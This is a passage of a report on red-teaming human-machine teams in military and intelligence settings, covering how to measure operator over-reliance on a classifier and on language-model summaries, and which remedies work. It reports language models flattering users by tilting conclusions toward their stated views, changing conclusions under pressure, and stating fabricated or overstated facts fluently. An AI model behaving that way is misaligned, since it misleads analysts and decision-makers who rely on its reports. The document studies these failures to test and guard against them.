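Mica Endsley, who later chaired the National Academies' committee, developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Testers freeze a simulation at moments the operator can't predict, blank the screens and ask what is happening. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. For the classifier, they might ask where the last vehicle was (perception), whether its label fitted the video (comprehension) and where it was likely to go next (projection).

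SAGAT replaces an operator's opinion of their own awareness with answers that testers can mark. But the freezes interrupt the work, and the questions can show operators what to watch. After being asked whether the video was live, an operator will probably start checking for a frozen picture. SAGAT also depends on memory. An operator may not remember a vehicle's speed but know exactly where to find it on the screen, in which case a wrong answer exaggerates their lack of awareness. But operators can also be unaware of information within reach, as the officers on the USS Vincennes were when they had the correct altitude on their consoles and didn't look at it. Testers can't stop a real operation to ask questions, so SAGAT is better suited to simulators.

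A prediction test examines the operator's mental model of the classifier by showing an image without its label and asking how likely the classifier is to get it right. If the classifier is right on only 70% of woodland images, an operator who answers "95%" for every one of them is overconfident in it. Answering "70%" every time shows that the operator knows the average but can't tell which labels to check. The most useful answers vary with the image, and are low for a half-hidden truck and high for a launcher in a clearing.

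An operator who knows where a machine fails may not act on that knowledge when four labels are waiting. Asking operators for predictions also makes them think about errors, so the red team should run this test after the measured sessions.

Records of how operators check the machine's work show their behaviour more directly. Damacharla and colleagues list eye tracking, how long a person's eyes rest on an area, and how often an operator intervenes. For the classifier, software can also log whether the operator replayed the video or enlarged the picture. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of driving automation, treats reduced monitoring as one form of reliance, because a driver who trusts the car will probably watch the road less.

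Checking less can be sensible where errors are rare, so testers should compare how often people check with the error rate in each place. Eye tracking also can't show whether someone took in what they looked at. An expert may recognise a truck in two seconds, while a tired novice may stare at it for twenty without recognising it.

### Counting overrides

The simplest measure of reliance is a count of the labels operators accept and override. Suppose a typical operator in the exercise overrides 4 of the 10 wrong labels and 9 of the 90 right ones in the early block. In the late block, after two hours of correct labels, the same operator overrides 2 of the 10 wrong and 3 of the 90 right. Assume that overriding a wrong label corrects it and overriding a right one makes it wrong.

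| | Early block | Late block | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels corrected | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong labels missed | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Right labels spoiled | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 85% | 89% | 90% |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 89% because the operator changes fewer correct labels to wrong ones. But the operator also misses more of the classifier's 10 errors, 8 instead of 6. A commander who saw only the accuracy figure would think the operator had improved. In both blocks the pair is less accurate than the classifier alone, so it does not achieve complementarity.

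The rate of agreement is also ambiguous. The operator accepts 87 labels in the early block and 95 in the late block. They may have learned how good the classifier is, or they may have stopped checking.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI when they should. Sixteen reported final accuracy, which doesn't show how people treated good and bad advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither rate distinguishes between right and wrong advice.

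Two better measures take into account the person's answer before they saw the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first kept their answer despite wrong advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, some of them by doctors, in *Beyond AI advice*. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its correct advice only 34% of the time, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

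Under-reliance appears from these figures to be the bigger problem, but this may partly reflect how researchers measure reliance. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided first and saw the advice afterwards. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. They have also examined the evidence themselves, which a complacent operator fails to do. A military classifier normally shows its label with the picture, so an experiment that asks for a decision first could easily underestimate complacency. Another weakness is that 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

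### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well an operator can tell wrong labels from right ones and how willing they are to challenge the machine. The calculation uses H, the share of wrong labels that the operator overrides, and F, the share of right labels that they override. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1.

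Sensitivity is d' = z(H) − z(F), where H is the proportion of wrong labels the operator overrides and F is the proportion of right labels they override. An operator who can't tell right labels from wrong ones overrides both equally often and has a d' of 0. The criterion is c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2. It is 0 when the operator misses wrong labels at the same rate as they override right ones, and it rises as they become more reluctant to override any label.

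| | Early block | Late block |
|---|---|---|
| H | 4/10 = 0.40, z = −0.25 | 2/10 = 0.20, z = −0.84 |
| F | 9/90 = 0.10, z = −1.28 | 3/90 = 0.033, z = −1.83 |
| d' | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| c | 0.77 | 1.34 |

Sensitivity barely changes, but the criterion rises sharply. The usual interpretation is that the operator can still tell a wrong label from a right one as well as before, but is less willing to challenge the classifier. If so, training in vehicle recognition would not address the problem.

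Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar shift that accuracy scores didn't reveal. They gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI tools that made no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme. Those who only explored the evidence kept much the same criterion as people without help. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. This is a reason not to assume that expert operators are immune, although the participants were members of the public and each completed only 20 puzzles.

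Applying the same formula to Berger and colleagues' average adoption rates, 34% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice, gives a d' of only about 0.43, with correct advice as the signal. Berger and colleagues likewise conclude that people can't discriminate well enough between good and bad advice, and that they use advice too little overall.

The usual reading of the classifier example has a weakness for measuring complacency, because the formulas assume that the operator judges every label in the same way. Suppose that in the late block the operator checks half the labels exactly as before and approves the other half without looking. H would fall from 0.40 to 0.20 and F from 0.10 to 0.05, giving a d' of 0.80 and a c of 1.24. This again looks mostly like a change in willingness, and it differs from the late block's actual result only in whether the operator overrides three right labels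 or four or five. Overrides alone therefore can't distinguish a cautious operator from one who has stopped checking half the labels, so the red team also needs the screen recordings.

The baseline session also helps in interpreting a low d'. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of decision aids, notes that people who find a task difficult may defer to automation even when they could discriminate better alone.

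### When errors have different costs

The accuracy figures weight all mistakes equally, but a missed wrong label can put a civilian truck on the target list, while a spoiled right label can leave an enemy launcher off it. If a missed wrong label is *k* times as serious as a spoiled right label, the weighted error total is 6*k* + 9 in the early block, 8*k* + 3 in the late block and 10*k* for the classifier alone.

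| Cost of a missed error (*k*) | Early block | Late block | Classifier alone | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 11 | 10 | Classifier alone |
| 2 | 21 | 19 | 20 | Late block |
| 5 | 39 | 43 | 50 | Early block |

The classifier alone is best when *k* is below 1.5, the late block when it is between 1.5 and 3, and the early block when it is above 3. A commander who thinks putting a civilian truck on the list is five times as bad as missing a launcher (*k* = 5) should therefore worry about the change from the early block to the late one, even though accuracy improved. The commander should choose *k* before the exercise, because anyone who has seen the results can pick a value that suits them.

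The criterion also implies a value for *k*. When 10% of labels are wrong, signal detection theory says the best criterion is where c × d' equals the natural logarithm of 9/*k*, with 9 being the ratio of right labels to wrong ones. Solving for *k* gives about 4.1 in the early block and 2.4 in the late block. The operator's choices are consistent with treating a missed error as four times as bad as a spoiled label at first and less than two and a half times as bad later, although nobody told the operator to change that balance.

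The proportion of wrong labels matters too. In woodland, where 30 labels in 100 are wrong, an operator with the early block's override rates would correct 12 and wrongly override 7 correct ones, raising accuracy from 70% to 75%. In the desert, where 5 in 100 are wrong, the same operator would correct 2 and wrongly override 9 or 10, lowering accuracy from 95% to about 88%. Real operators would probably adjust their behaviour to the terrain, but the calculation shows why one accuracy score can't describe a team that works in both places.

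### How many trials are enough

Ten wrong labels are too few to judge one operator. If an operator catches 4 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 12% to 74%. If they catch 2 of 10, it runs from about 3% to 56%. The early block's d' of 1.03 has a margin of error of roughly 0.9, so the claim that sensitivity barely changed is very uncertain for a single operator.

A rate of 0% or 100% also causes difficulty, because its z is infinite. One common correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. An operator who overrode every wrong label and no right ones would then have a d' of about 4.2. The same perfect score on a longer test would give a higher d', so such scores aren't comparable between tests of different lengths.

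The whole exercise gives more precise estimates. If the 20 operators together catch 80 of 200 wrong labels in the early block and 40 of 200 in the late block, the intervals are about 33–47% and 15–26%. However, these intervals assume that the 200 results in each block are independent, and a careless operator is likely to miss several labels. With a correlation of only 0.1 between results from the same person, 200 labels provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. Having the same people complete both blocks helps, because the red team can compare each operator's early and late results.

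Even a test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the true failure rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

This limit matters most for the first wrong label after the clean run, which each operator sees only once. If all 20 operators catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. If all 60 operators in the unit caught it, the limit would fall to 5%. To show that operators miss fewer than 1 in 100 such errors, the red team would need about 300 independent trials without a miss, which would take five times as many operators as the unit has.

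## What changes when the user is an intelligence analyst?

Suppose an analyst has 60 reports about an enemy brigade and two hours to judge whether it has received new rocket launchers. The analyst asks a language model for a summary. In one report, an informant has heard that launchers "may arrive in spring". The summary says that launchers arrived in spring, and the analyst writes that the brigade probably has them.

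In the classifier exercise, the red team knew which vehicles were trucks, but here nobody may ever learn what the brigade had. If they do, it may take months, and by then the analyst is unlikely to connect the mistake with the summary. The analyst's output is also a probability, so if the analyst puts the chance of launchers at 70% and there are none, the judgement may still have been sound. Finding a problem would take a long record, in which about 70 of every 100 such judgements should turn out to be true. With so little feedback, analysts have few chances to learn when to rely on the model.

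Meanwhile the mistake can spread. Suppose two colleagues copy the finding into their own reports. A fourth analyst finds all three reports and treats them as independent. This analyst starts with even odds that the launchers exist and thinks each report is three times as likely to appear if they do as if they don't. One report would raise the probability to 75%, while three independent reports would multiply the odds by 27 and raise it to 96%. That 96% rests on one misread sentence, and the fourth analyst never saw the model's output.

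Neither the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook nor its binding manual covers a language model that summarises reports. The guidebook excludes decision aids that don't act physically, and the manual doesn't yet cover generative AI.

### Standards for written analysis

Analysts in all US intelligence agencies must meet the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. According to the Belfer Center (2024), the directive implements a law that drew on the inquiries into the 9/11 attacks and the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Analysis must be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, including describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, separating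 evidence from judgement and considering alternatives.

The directive assigns percentage ranges to words for probability, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 95–99% for "almost certain". The copied reports would therefore have raised the assessment of the launchers from "likely" to "almost certain", skipping "very likely".

Likelihood concerns the event, while confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. The analyst in the example should have written that the brigade is likely to have launchers, and then, in a separate sentence, that confidence is low because the claim rests on one informant. A language model's certainty score is not clearly a likelihood or a confidence level. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), from the US national laboratory PNNL, addresses how analysts interpret such scores,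 and its abstract says that the effect on trust and reliance remains unclear.

The directive doesn't mention AI, but it requires analysts to identify the sources and methods behind a judgement, which arguably covers a machine summary. Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, warns that analysts under time pressure may accept generated text uncritically. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* calls for an explicit rule that analysts mark what the AI contributed and describe the prompts they used. A label would help the fourth analyst see that the three reports share one origin, but only if everyone who copied the finding also copied the label.

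Language models appear to meet some of the standards much better than others. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) reports that researchers scored the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on ODNI's rating scale. The models did best on alternatives, relevance and logical argument. They struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and distinguish facts from assumptions and judgements. This combination is awkward because it makes a text persuasive but hard to check.

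Particle News' *CIA to embed AI coworkers in analyst tools* reports that the CIA plans to use AI assistants to draft key judgements and check work against tradecraft standards, with analysts signing off the result. If the same model drafts a judgement and checks it, the check may repeat an error made in the draft. A red team should test the checker with a draft that is well argued but badly sourced.

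### A scorecard for the machine

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table, or MAST, applies the nine tradecraft standards to software. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) proposes scoring a tool from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent") on each standard, though its worked examples are notional. A summariser would score well on separating evidence from judgement if it linked each summary to the reports behind it, but badly on considering alternatives if it offered only one reading of messy data.

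In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) tested whether a better score changes how people use a tool. They built two versions of a text summariser called READIT. One had features such as access to the original documents and information about how the system worked, while the other had little beyond what the task required. The researchers randomly assigned 23 intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security to one of the two versions. Each analyst had about an hour to find the cause of a terrorist threat to a fictional city and write a 250-word report. The files included "red herring" documents that supported plausible but wrong explanations. Four researchers then compared each report with the known answer.

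A parallel experiment gave 146 airport security officers a tool that compared two photographs and said whether they showed the same person. The results were:

| Measure | Analysts, richer tool | Analysts, plain tool | Officers, richer tool | Officers, plain tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 12 | 73 | 73 |
| Scorecard total (9 to 36) | 27.8 | 19.9 | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| General trust score | 5.11 | 4.42 | 4.62 | 4.18 |
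| Performance | 2.82 (report rating) | 3.33 (report rating) | 77% correct | 75% correct |

Both groups gave the richer tool a significantly higher scorecard total. General trust rose significantly only among the officers, though the analysts scored the richer tool higher on questions about its purpose. Performance did not differ significantly in either experiment.

The analysts with the richer tool wrote slightly worse reports, but the sample is too small to tell whether the tool hurt or helped. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 2.1 points worse to 1.1 points better. The officers' results are more informative. The face-matching software was right on about 60% of the hard pairs and more than 95% of the easy ones. Half the pairs were hard, so the software would have scored about 78% alone, and neither group of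 officers beat that.

Higher trust without better performance should worry a red team. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether trust matched how well the tools worked. They also suspect that some analysts misread a chart in the richer version of READIT. Larger bubbles on the chart marked more normal topics, but analysts looking for something abnormal may have taken the largest bubbles for the most important ones. The tool would still have earned credit for the chart, because the scorecard rates what a tool displays and not what analysts do with it.

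*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turns the scorecard into a nine-step design method and adds that analysts using the richer version of READIT took about ten minutes longer on average. Two of the scorecard's creators co-authored both papers, so an independent trial would be valuable. Researchers could plant a false statement in READIT's summaries and compare how many analysts catch it with each version.

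### Testing in the analyst's own setting

In January 2021, the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland held a workshop on operational testing of AI. Participants called the human operator "the most important asset in the human machine system" and complained that developers often treat people as an afterthought. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?* makes nine recommendations. On testing, it advises agencies to treat the person as part of the system, measure what matters rather than what is easy, keep testing throughout a tool's life, match tests to the setting where the tool will be used, and simulate users. To build justified trust, it recommends choosing suitable roles for AI, setting realistic expectations, involving users in design, and developing ways to certify systems. It leaves ethics unresolved.

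These are experts' opinions, not test results. Much of the concern is about tools that nobody adopts. One example is software for planning air operations, which operators didn't understand or trust, according to anecdotal accounts. An agency that judges success by adoption has little reason to look for over-trust, though ARLIS calls over-trust and under-trust equally problematic.

The advice to match the test to its setting is hard to follow in intelligence work, where a judgement may pass through several offices before anyone acts on it. A one-hour exercise can't reproduce that. A red team could approximate it by giving one analyst a faulty summary, passing the resulting report to a reviewer, and then giving the reviewed version to a colleague writing a wider assessment. The team would record where the error disappears and whether the wording becomes more certain at each step. ARLIS also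 suggests collecting data unobtrusively from tools already in use. A log of how often analysts open the documents behind a summary would show whether they check sources less often over months.

*AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024), by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), looks at the people who receive the analysis. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned it to find out how to communicate AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision-makers, according to Tsolova's *Centre for Emerging Technology & Security publish report on AI* (2024). The seven-month study covered assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and other departments. According to its foreword, questions of bias and source validation apply to AI as much as to traditional sources.

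A minister can't question a tool if they don't know an analyst used it. A British exercise could therefore give officials a finished assessment and ask them which claims depend on a machine and how strong the evidence is. Officials who can't answer may over-rely on a system they have never seen.

UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* reports that an earlier study by the same centre found that much depends on the analyst's expertise, and that anyone introducing machine learning needs to understand how analysts work in practice. An expert in a region or a weapon isn't necessarily an expert in AI. Ellison, of the University of Lancashire, writes that most analysts receive little training in what AI outputs represent.

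### Fluent errors

The most direct recent experiment comes from the German armed forces' university in Munich. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 soldiers 50 news articles and half an hour to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria. Fourteen had a tool that used a language model to answer questions and summarise texts, and fifteen had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts supplied the reference answers, taking an average of nearly four hours each.

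The soldiers with AI scored more than six and a half points higher over 21 items worth one to three points each. They did clearly better on short factual questions, but not on questions needing longer, more argumentative answers. Their probability estimates were also closer to the experts', but not necessarily more accurate, since experts can share a mistake.

Two of the questions were meant to mislead. One asked which other nations took part in the US air strike that followed, and the right answer was "none". The AI search answered both incorrectly because it always found some passage that looked like an answer. A red team can do the same with little effort by asking about things the files don't contain, then counting how many analysts report that there is no evidence and how many repeat the tool's answer.

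In other tests of the summariser, Nitzl and colleagues also noticed that it added too much general knowledge from the model's training. This makes famous historical cases risky for an exercise, since the training data may include how they ended. A fictional case with a built-in answer, like the one Salehi and colleagues used, avoids this problem and lets the red team be certain of the right answer, which analysts can't be in real intelligence work.

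*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluent, persuasive language may make automation bias worse. Readers often treat clumsy writing as a sign of careless work, but a language model's mistakes lack that sign. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which researchers planted misinformation in a model's answers and measured how far it influenced participants' final answers. People who relied on the model too much kept returning to its responses during the task. Those who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently once they had verified a response.

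In the brigade example, the red team would give half the analysts an accurate summary and the other half a summary that changes "may arrive" to "arrived". It would compare how often analysts in each group report that the launchers are there, and what probability they give. Screen recordings would show which analysts opened the original report.

A questionnaire would be a poor substitute for testing how false statements affect analysts' reasoning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of specific false statements on their reasoning.

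The planted errors should include some in routine work. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) analysed ten months of use by 45 cybersecurity analysts, who asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, or about seven each per month. Most of the questions concerned routine, low-risk work such as interpreting technical data and editing text. An exercise that tests only high-stakes judgements would miss the tasks where analysts are most likely to have stopped checking the AI's output.

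### Invented and misused sources

In a controlled experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing people sources made them rely less on a model's wrong answers and more on its correct ones. They also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained contradictions. The participants were answering difficult factual questions, so the benefit may be smaller for analysts judging whether an informant is lying.

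The benefit also depends on whether the sources support the answer. A red team should test several kinds of bad reference, because analysts would need different habits to catch them:

| Planted reference | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A report number that doesn't exist | Trying to open the report |
| A real report that doesn't support the claim | Reading the relevant passage |
| A real report that supports the claim but copied it from the same machine summary | Tracing the claim back to its origin |
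| A real report from a source that the agency has since discredited | Checking the source's record |

Software could detect the nonexistent report, and an agency should probably fix that fault before it spends analysts' time on an exercise. The copied claim is the most dangerous fault in the brigade example, because an analyst who carefully opens all three reports will find the same statement in each and feel more certain. An analyst who does spot a bad reference may delete it but keep the claim. Observers should therefore record separately whether an analyst opened a reference, noticed the fault, and changed the judgement.

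### Agreement with the analyst's own view

Language models are often sycophantic, meaning they tilt their answers towards what the user seems to believe. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found sycophancy in every model tested. It was markedly stronger on subjective tasks with no single right answer, and much of intelligence analysis is like this. The models also deferred more to claims attributed to an expert than to the user's own opinion. Making a model reason step by step usually reduced sycophancy in its final answers, but could also mask it.

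Choosing the most capable model may not reduce the risk that it defers to the analyst. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) gave 14 leading models data with a known answer, then pressured them to reach a particular conclusion. The models that were most accurate without pressure were often the most likely to change their conclusions under pressure. An agency that buys the model with the best test scores could get one that readily agrees with its analysts.

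Both papers tested models without analysts, so a red team would need two stages. In the first, it gives the model the same file on the brigade several times and changes only the prompt. One version is neutral, one says the analyst expects an attack, and one says the analyst expects a training exercise. Further versions attribute these views to a senior officer. If the estimated chance of an attack is 40% with the neutral prompt, 65% when the analyst expects an attack and 20% when the analyst expects an exercise, the estimate depends heavily on the opinion stated in the prompt.

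The second stage brings in the analysts, who each write down an initial estimate of the chance of an attack and discuss it with the model. The red team then supplies new evidence that, in the view of an independent panel, should lower that chance by 20 percentage points. Half the analysts use a model that the red team has set to agree with them, and the others use one that argues both sides. If the first group lowers its estimates by 5 points on average and the second by 18, the model's agreement has made analysts slower to change their minds. Some analysts should start with a file that suggests an attack and others with one that suggests an exercise, and the new evidence should point the other way in each case, so that a general tendency to expect attacks doesn't distort the result.

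Analysts can also use models to challenge their own conclusions. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that AI can test competing hypotheses on a scale that was previously too laborious, and the New Hampshire scores for alternatives partly support this. But an analyst can easily ask for three alternatives, receive three weak ones, and feel that the original view has survived a challenge. In a fictional case, the red team knows the true explanation, so it can check whether the alternatives included it and whether the analyst took it seriously.

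### Exercises for analysts

d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming*, recommend exercises in which intelligence staff use AI tools in a controlled environment, followed by structured reflection. Their report comes from NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Participants received a threat scenario and used an unrestricted AI tool to evaluate and revise an idea for attacking an adversarial group. The researchers studied the prompts and found that people used the tool to gather information and evaluate ideas as well as to generate them.

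Here, red-teaming meant thinking up attacks, not testing the participants and their tool. The researchers analysed what participants asked, so they can't tell whether participants accepted bad answers. They also expect exercises to persuade staff that AI enhances human judgement, whereas a red team would check whether staff trust AI too much.

The format would still suit such a red team if two things changed. The tool would give some wrong answers that the staff had prepared, and the reflection would start by showing each participant which of those answers were in their report.

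## Do the exercises, and the remedies they lead to, work?

There is better evidence that red-team exercises find failures than that they lead to fixes that work. An exercise is worth running only if it reveals failures that ordinary tests miss and the changes that follow make the team safer. A red team can find a real weakness that nobody then fixes, and a unit can make a change that doesn't help.

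No published study appears to compare human-machine teams that went through red-teaming with similar teams that didn't. Red-team reports on AI models rarely include a baseline either, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). Military advocates of red-teaming mostly rely on cases. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, uses doctrine, historical examples and interviews to argue for red teams down to battalion level. A retired general interviewed for the article credits red-team analysis with helping the US 7th Infantry Division succeed in Panama, but the division might have succeeded without it.

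A red team's warning may change very little even when it is correct. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) recalls serving on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013. The team challenged the command's assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban once the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Afghan forces collapsed in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The planners acknowledged both warnings at the time but struggled to put them into formal plans, because nobody had ordered them to plan for those outcomes. Gerber doesn't count the team's warnings that proved wrong, so the case can't show how often such teams are right.

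### Covert tests at airports

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from US airports, where scanners and screeners look for weapons together. Undercover red teams from the Department of Homeland Security pose as passengers and try to get past them. ABC News reported in 2015 that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. In one, a tester set off an alarm, but the screener who then patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

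The machine gave a correct warning in that case, so it would have passed if tested alone. Roth (2015), then the department's inspector general, told Congress that the tests had examined the checkpoint as a whole and found failures in technology, procedures and people. This is good evidence that testing people and machines together can expose failures that testing the equipment alone would miss.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, responded with dozens of changes. Neffenger, its administrator at the time, said these included better scanners, stronger procedures and more threat testing of officers. Fortune (2017) reported a failure rate of about 80% in another round of covert tests that year.

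The share of testers who got through fell from 96% to 80%, which is still four out of five. If the second round also had 70 tests, chance probably doesn't explain the fall. But the details are secret, and the testers may have used different methods or airports. TSA also changed many things at once, so we can't tell from the figures which change helped. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) again found weaknesses in the screeners, the equipment and the procedures.

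### Training and explanations

After an exercise, the easiest remedy is usually to train operators by showing them how the machine fails. There is little direct evidence that this works for soldiers. Defense One (2026) reported that West Point's efforts to teach cadets about AI "seemed to work", but it relied on Kahn and colleagues' comparison of cadets with the public, and cadets were not randomly assigned to receive the teaching.

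Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that compared types of training in a simplified game. Training in coordination raised people's trust in their machine teammates, but their teams did no better than the control group. A more useful trial for the classifier would show half the operators its real mistakes in woodland, give the other half the same amount of practice on correct labels, and test everyone a month later.

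Designers often add explanations hoping users will spot faulty reasoning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 people who judged used-car prices. An AI combined evidence from photographs and technical specifications, and its advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice. Others also saw what it had concluded from each kind of evidence, a written explanation, or both.

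Both additions made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. With the richer display, people overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%. Explanations still improved overall accuracy. This is possible because most of the advice was correct, so someone who accepted all of it would score 75% without catching any errors.

Participants also treated agreement between the photographs and the specifications as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the two agreed. A military display showing that radar and video both indicate a launcher could similarly lead operators to trust the identification, even when one decoy has fooled both sensors.

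Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that adding explanations didn't improve it further. Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from the AI's errors either. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors who saw only the AI's label were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5% for members of the public. Highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference.

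Explanations may be more useful when operators trust a machine too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting aid. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were averse to the algorithm instead of showing automation bias, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explanations reduced that aversion.

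This is some of the best evidence from soldiers. However, a soldier can be less willing to approve a machine's strike recommendations without being better able to tell which ones are wrong. If explanations simply make people accept more advice, they will help a unit that rejects too many correct labels and harm one that approves too many wrong ones. A red team needs to know which problem the unit has before recommending explanations.

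### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", interrupting a quick decision to make someone think about it. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. For finding the right ingredient, the results were:

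| Condition | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Any of the three forcing steps | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced over-reliance, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. They barely changed overall accuracy. Judging by the averages, people who had to stop and think did slightly worse when the AI was right, scoring roughly 67% instead of 72%. That could be a good trade for a commander who considers missing an error much worse than rejecting a correct label.

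Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between these three steps, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first is the best of them. The experiment displayed the AI's confidence only when the AI was uncertain, and this made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone.

Answering before hearing the AI's advice didn't protect people in the two simulations described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants identified a target as an enemy or a civilian ally, then heard a robot's opinion and could change their answer. The robot's advice was random, yet it reduced their accuracy by about 20%. They were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they resisted the more dangerous bad advice to some extent.

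Forcing steps also take time. A 30-second wait would have taken half of the minute the Patriot crew had before firing at the Tornado. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoyed mental effort benefited most. A hurried unit may switch a forcing step off, so a retest should check whether operators still use it after a few months.

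### Accountability and a second reviewer

Holding people responsible for mistakes may encourage them to check more, but attempts to make pilots accountable didn't significantly improve their performance. The closest recent evidence comes from experiments that paid people for accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Just having access to the advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, and people gave more wrong answers and felt more confident.

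When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants asked for advice less often, answered more accurately and admitted uncertainty somewhat more, though still far less than people without AI. A bonus is a different incentive from the prospect of an investigation after a fatal strike, but the result suggests that incentives alone won't restore a person's independent judgement. An operator who can only approve or reject a label cannot record doubt, so the unit could cheaply add an "unsure" button and test whether operators use it on woodland images.

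People often suggest requiring a second person to approve each label, but no trial of this remedy with a military decision aid seems to have been published. Its value depends on whether the second person checks the evidence independently. In a related study of group decisions, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers in groups of three and found that groups whose members really disagreed were better at avoiding a biased search for information than groups with an assigned devil's advocate. In *Improving deliberation*, Jason Collins describes the wider evidence on devil's advocates as mixed, with less research outside the laboratory.

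A second reviewer who sees "launcher, approved" may therefore add little, even when told to be critical. The unit could instead show the reviewer the video without the label or the first operator's decision. This would take more time, so it may be practical only for labels that could lead to a strike.

### Criticisms of red-teaming

The most damaging criticism is that exercises become mere show. Majumdar and colleagues write that red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation tracks the findings, fixes the important ones and checks the fixes. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) warns that red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process" if nobody reports what changed.

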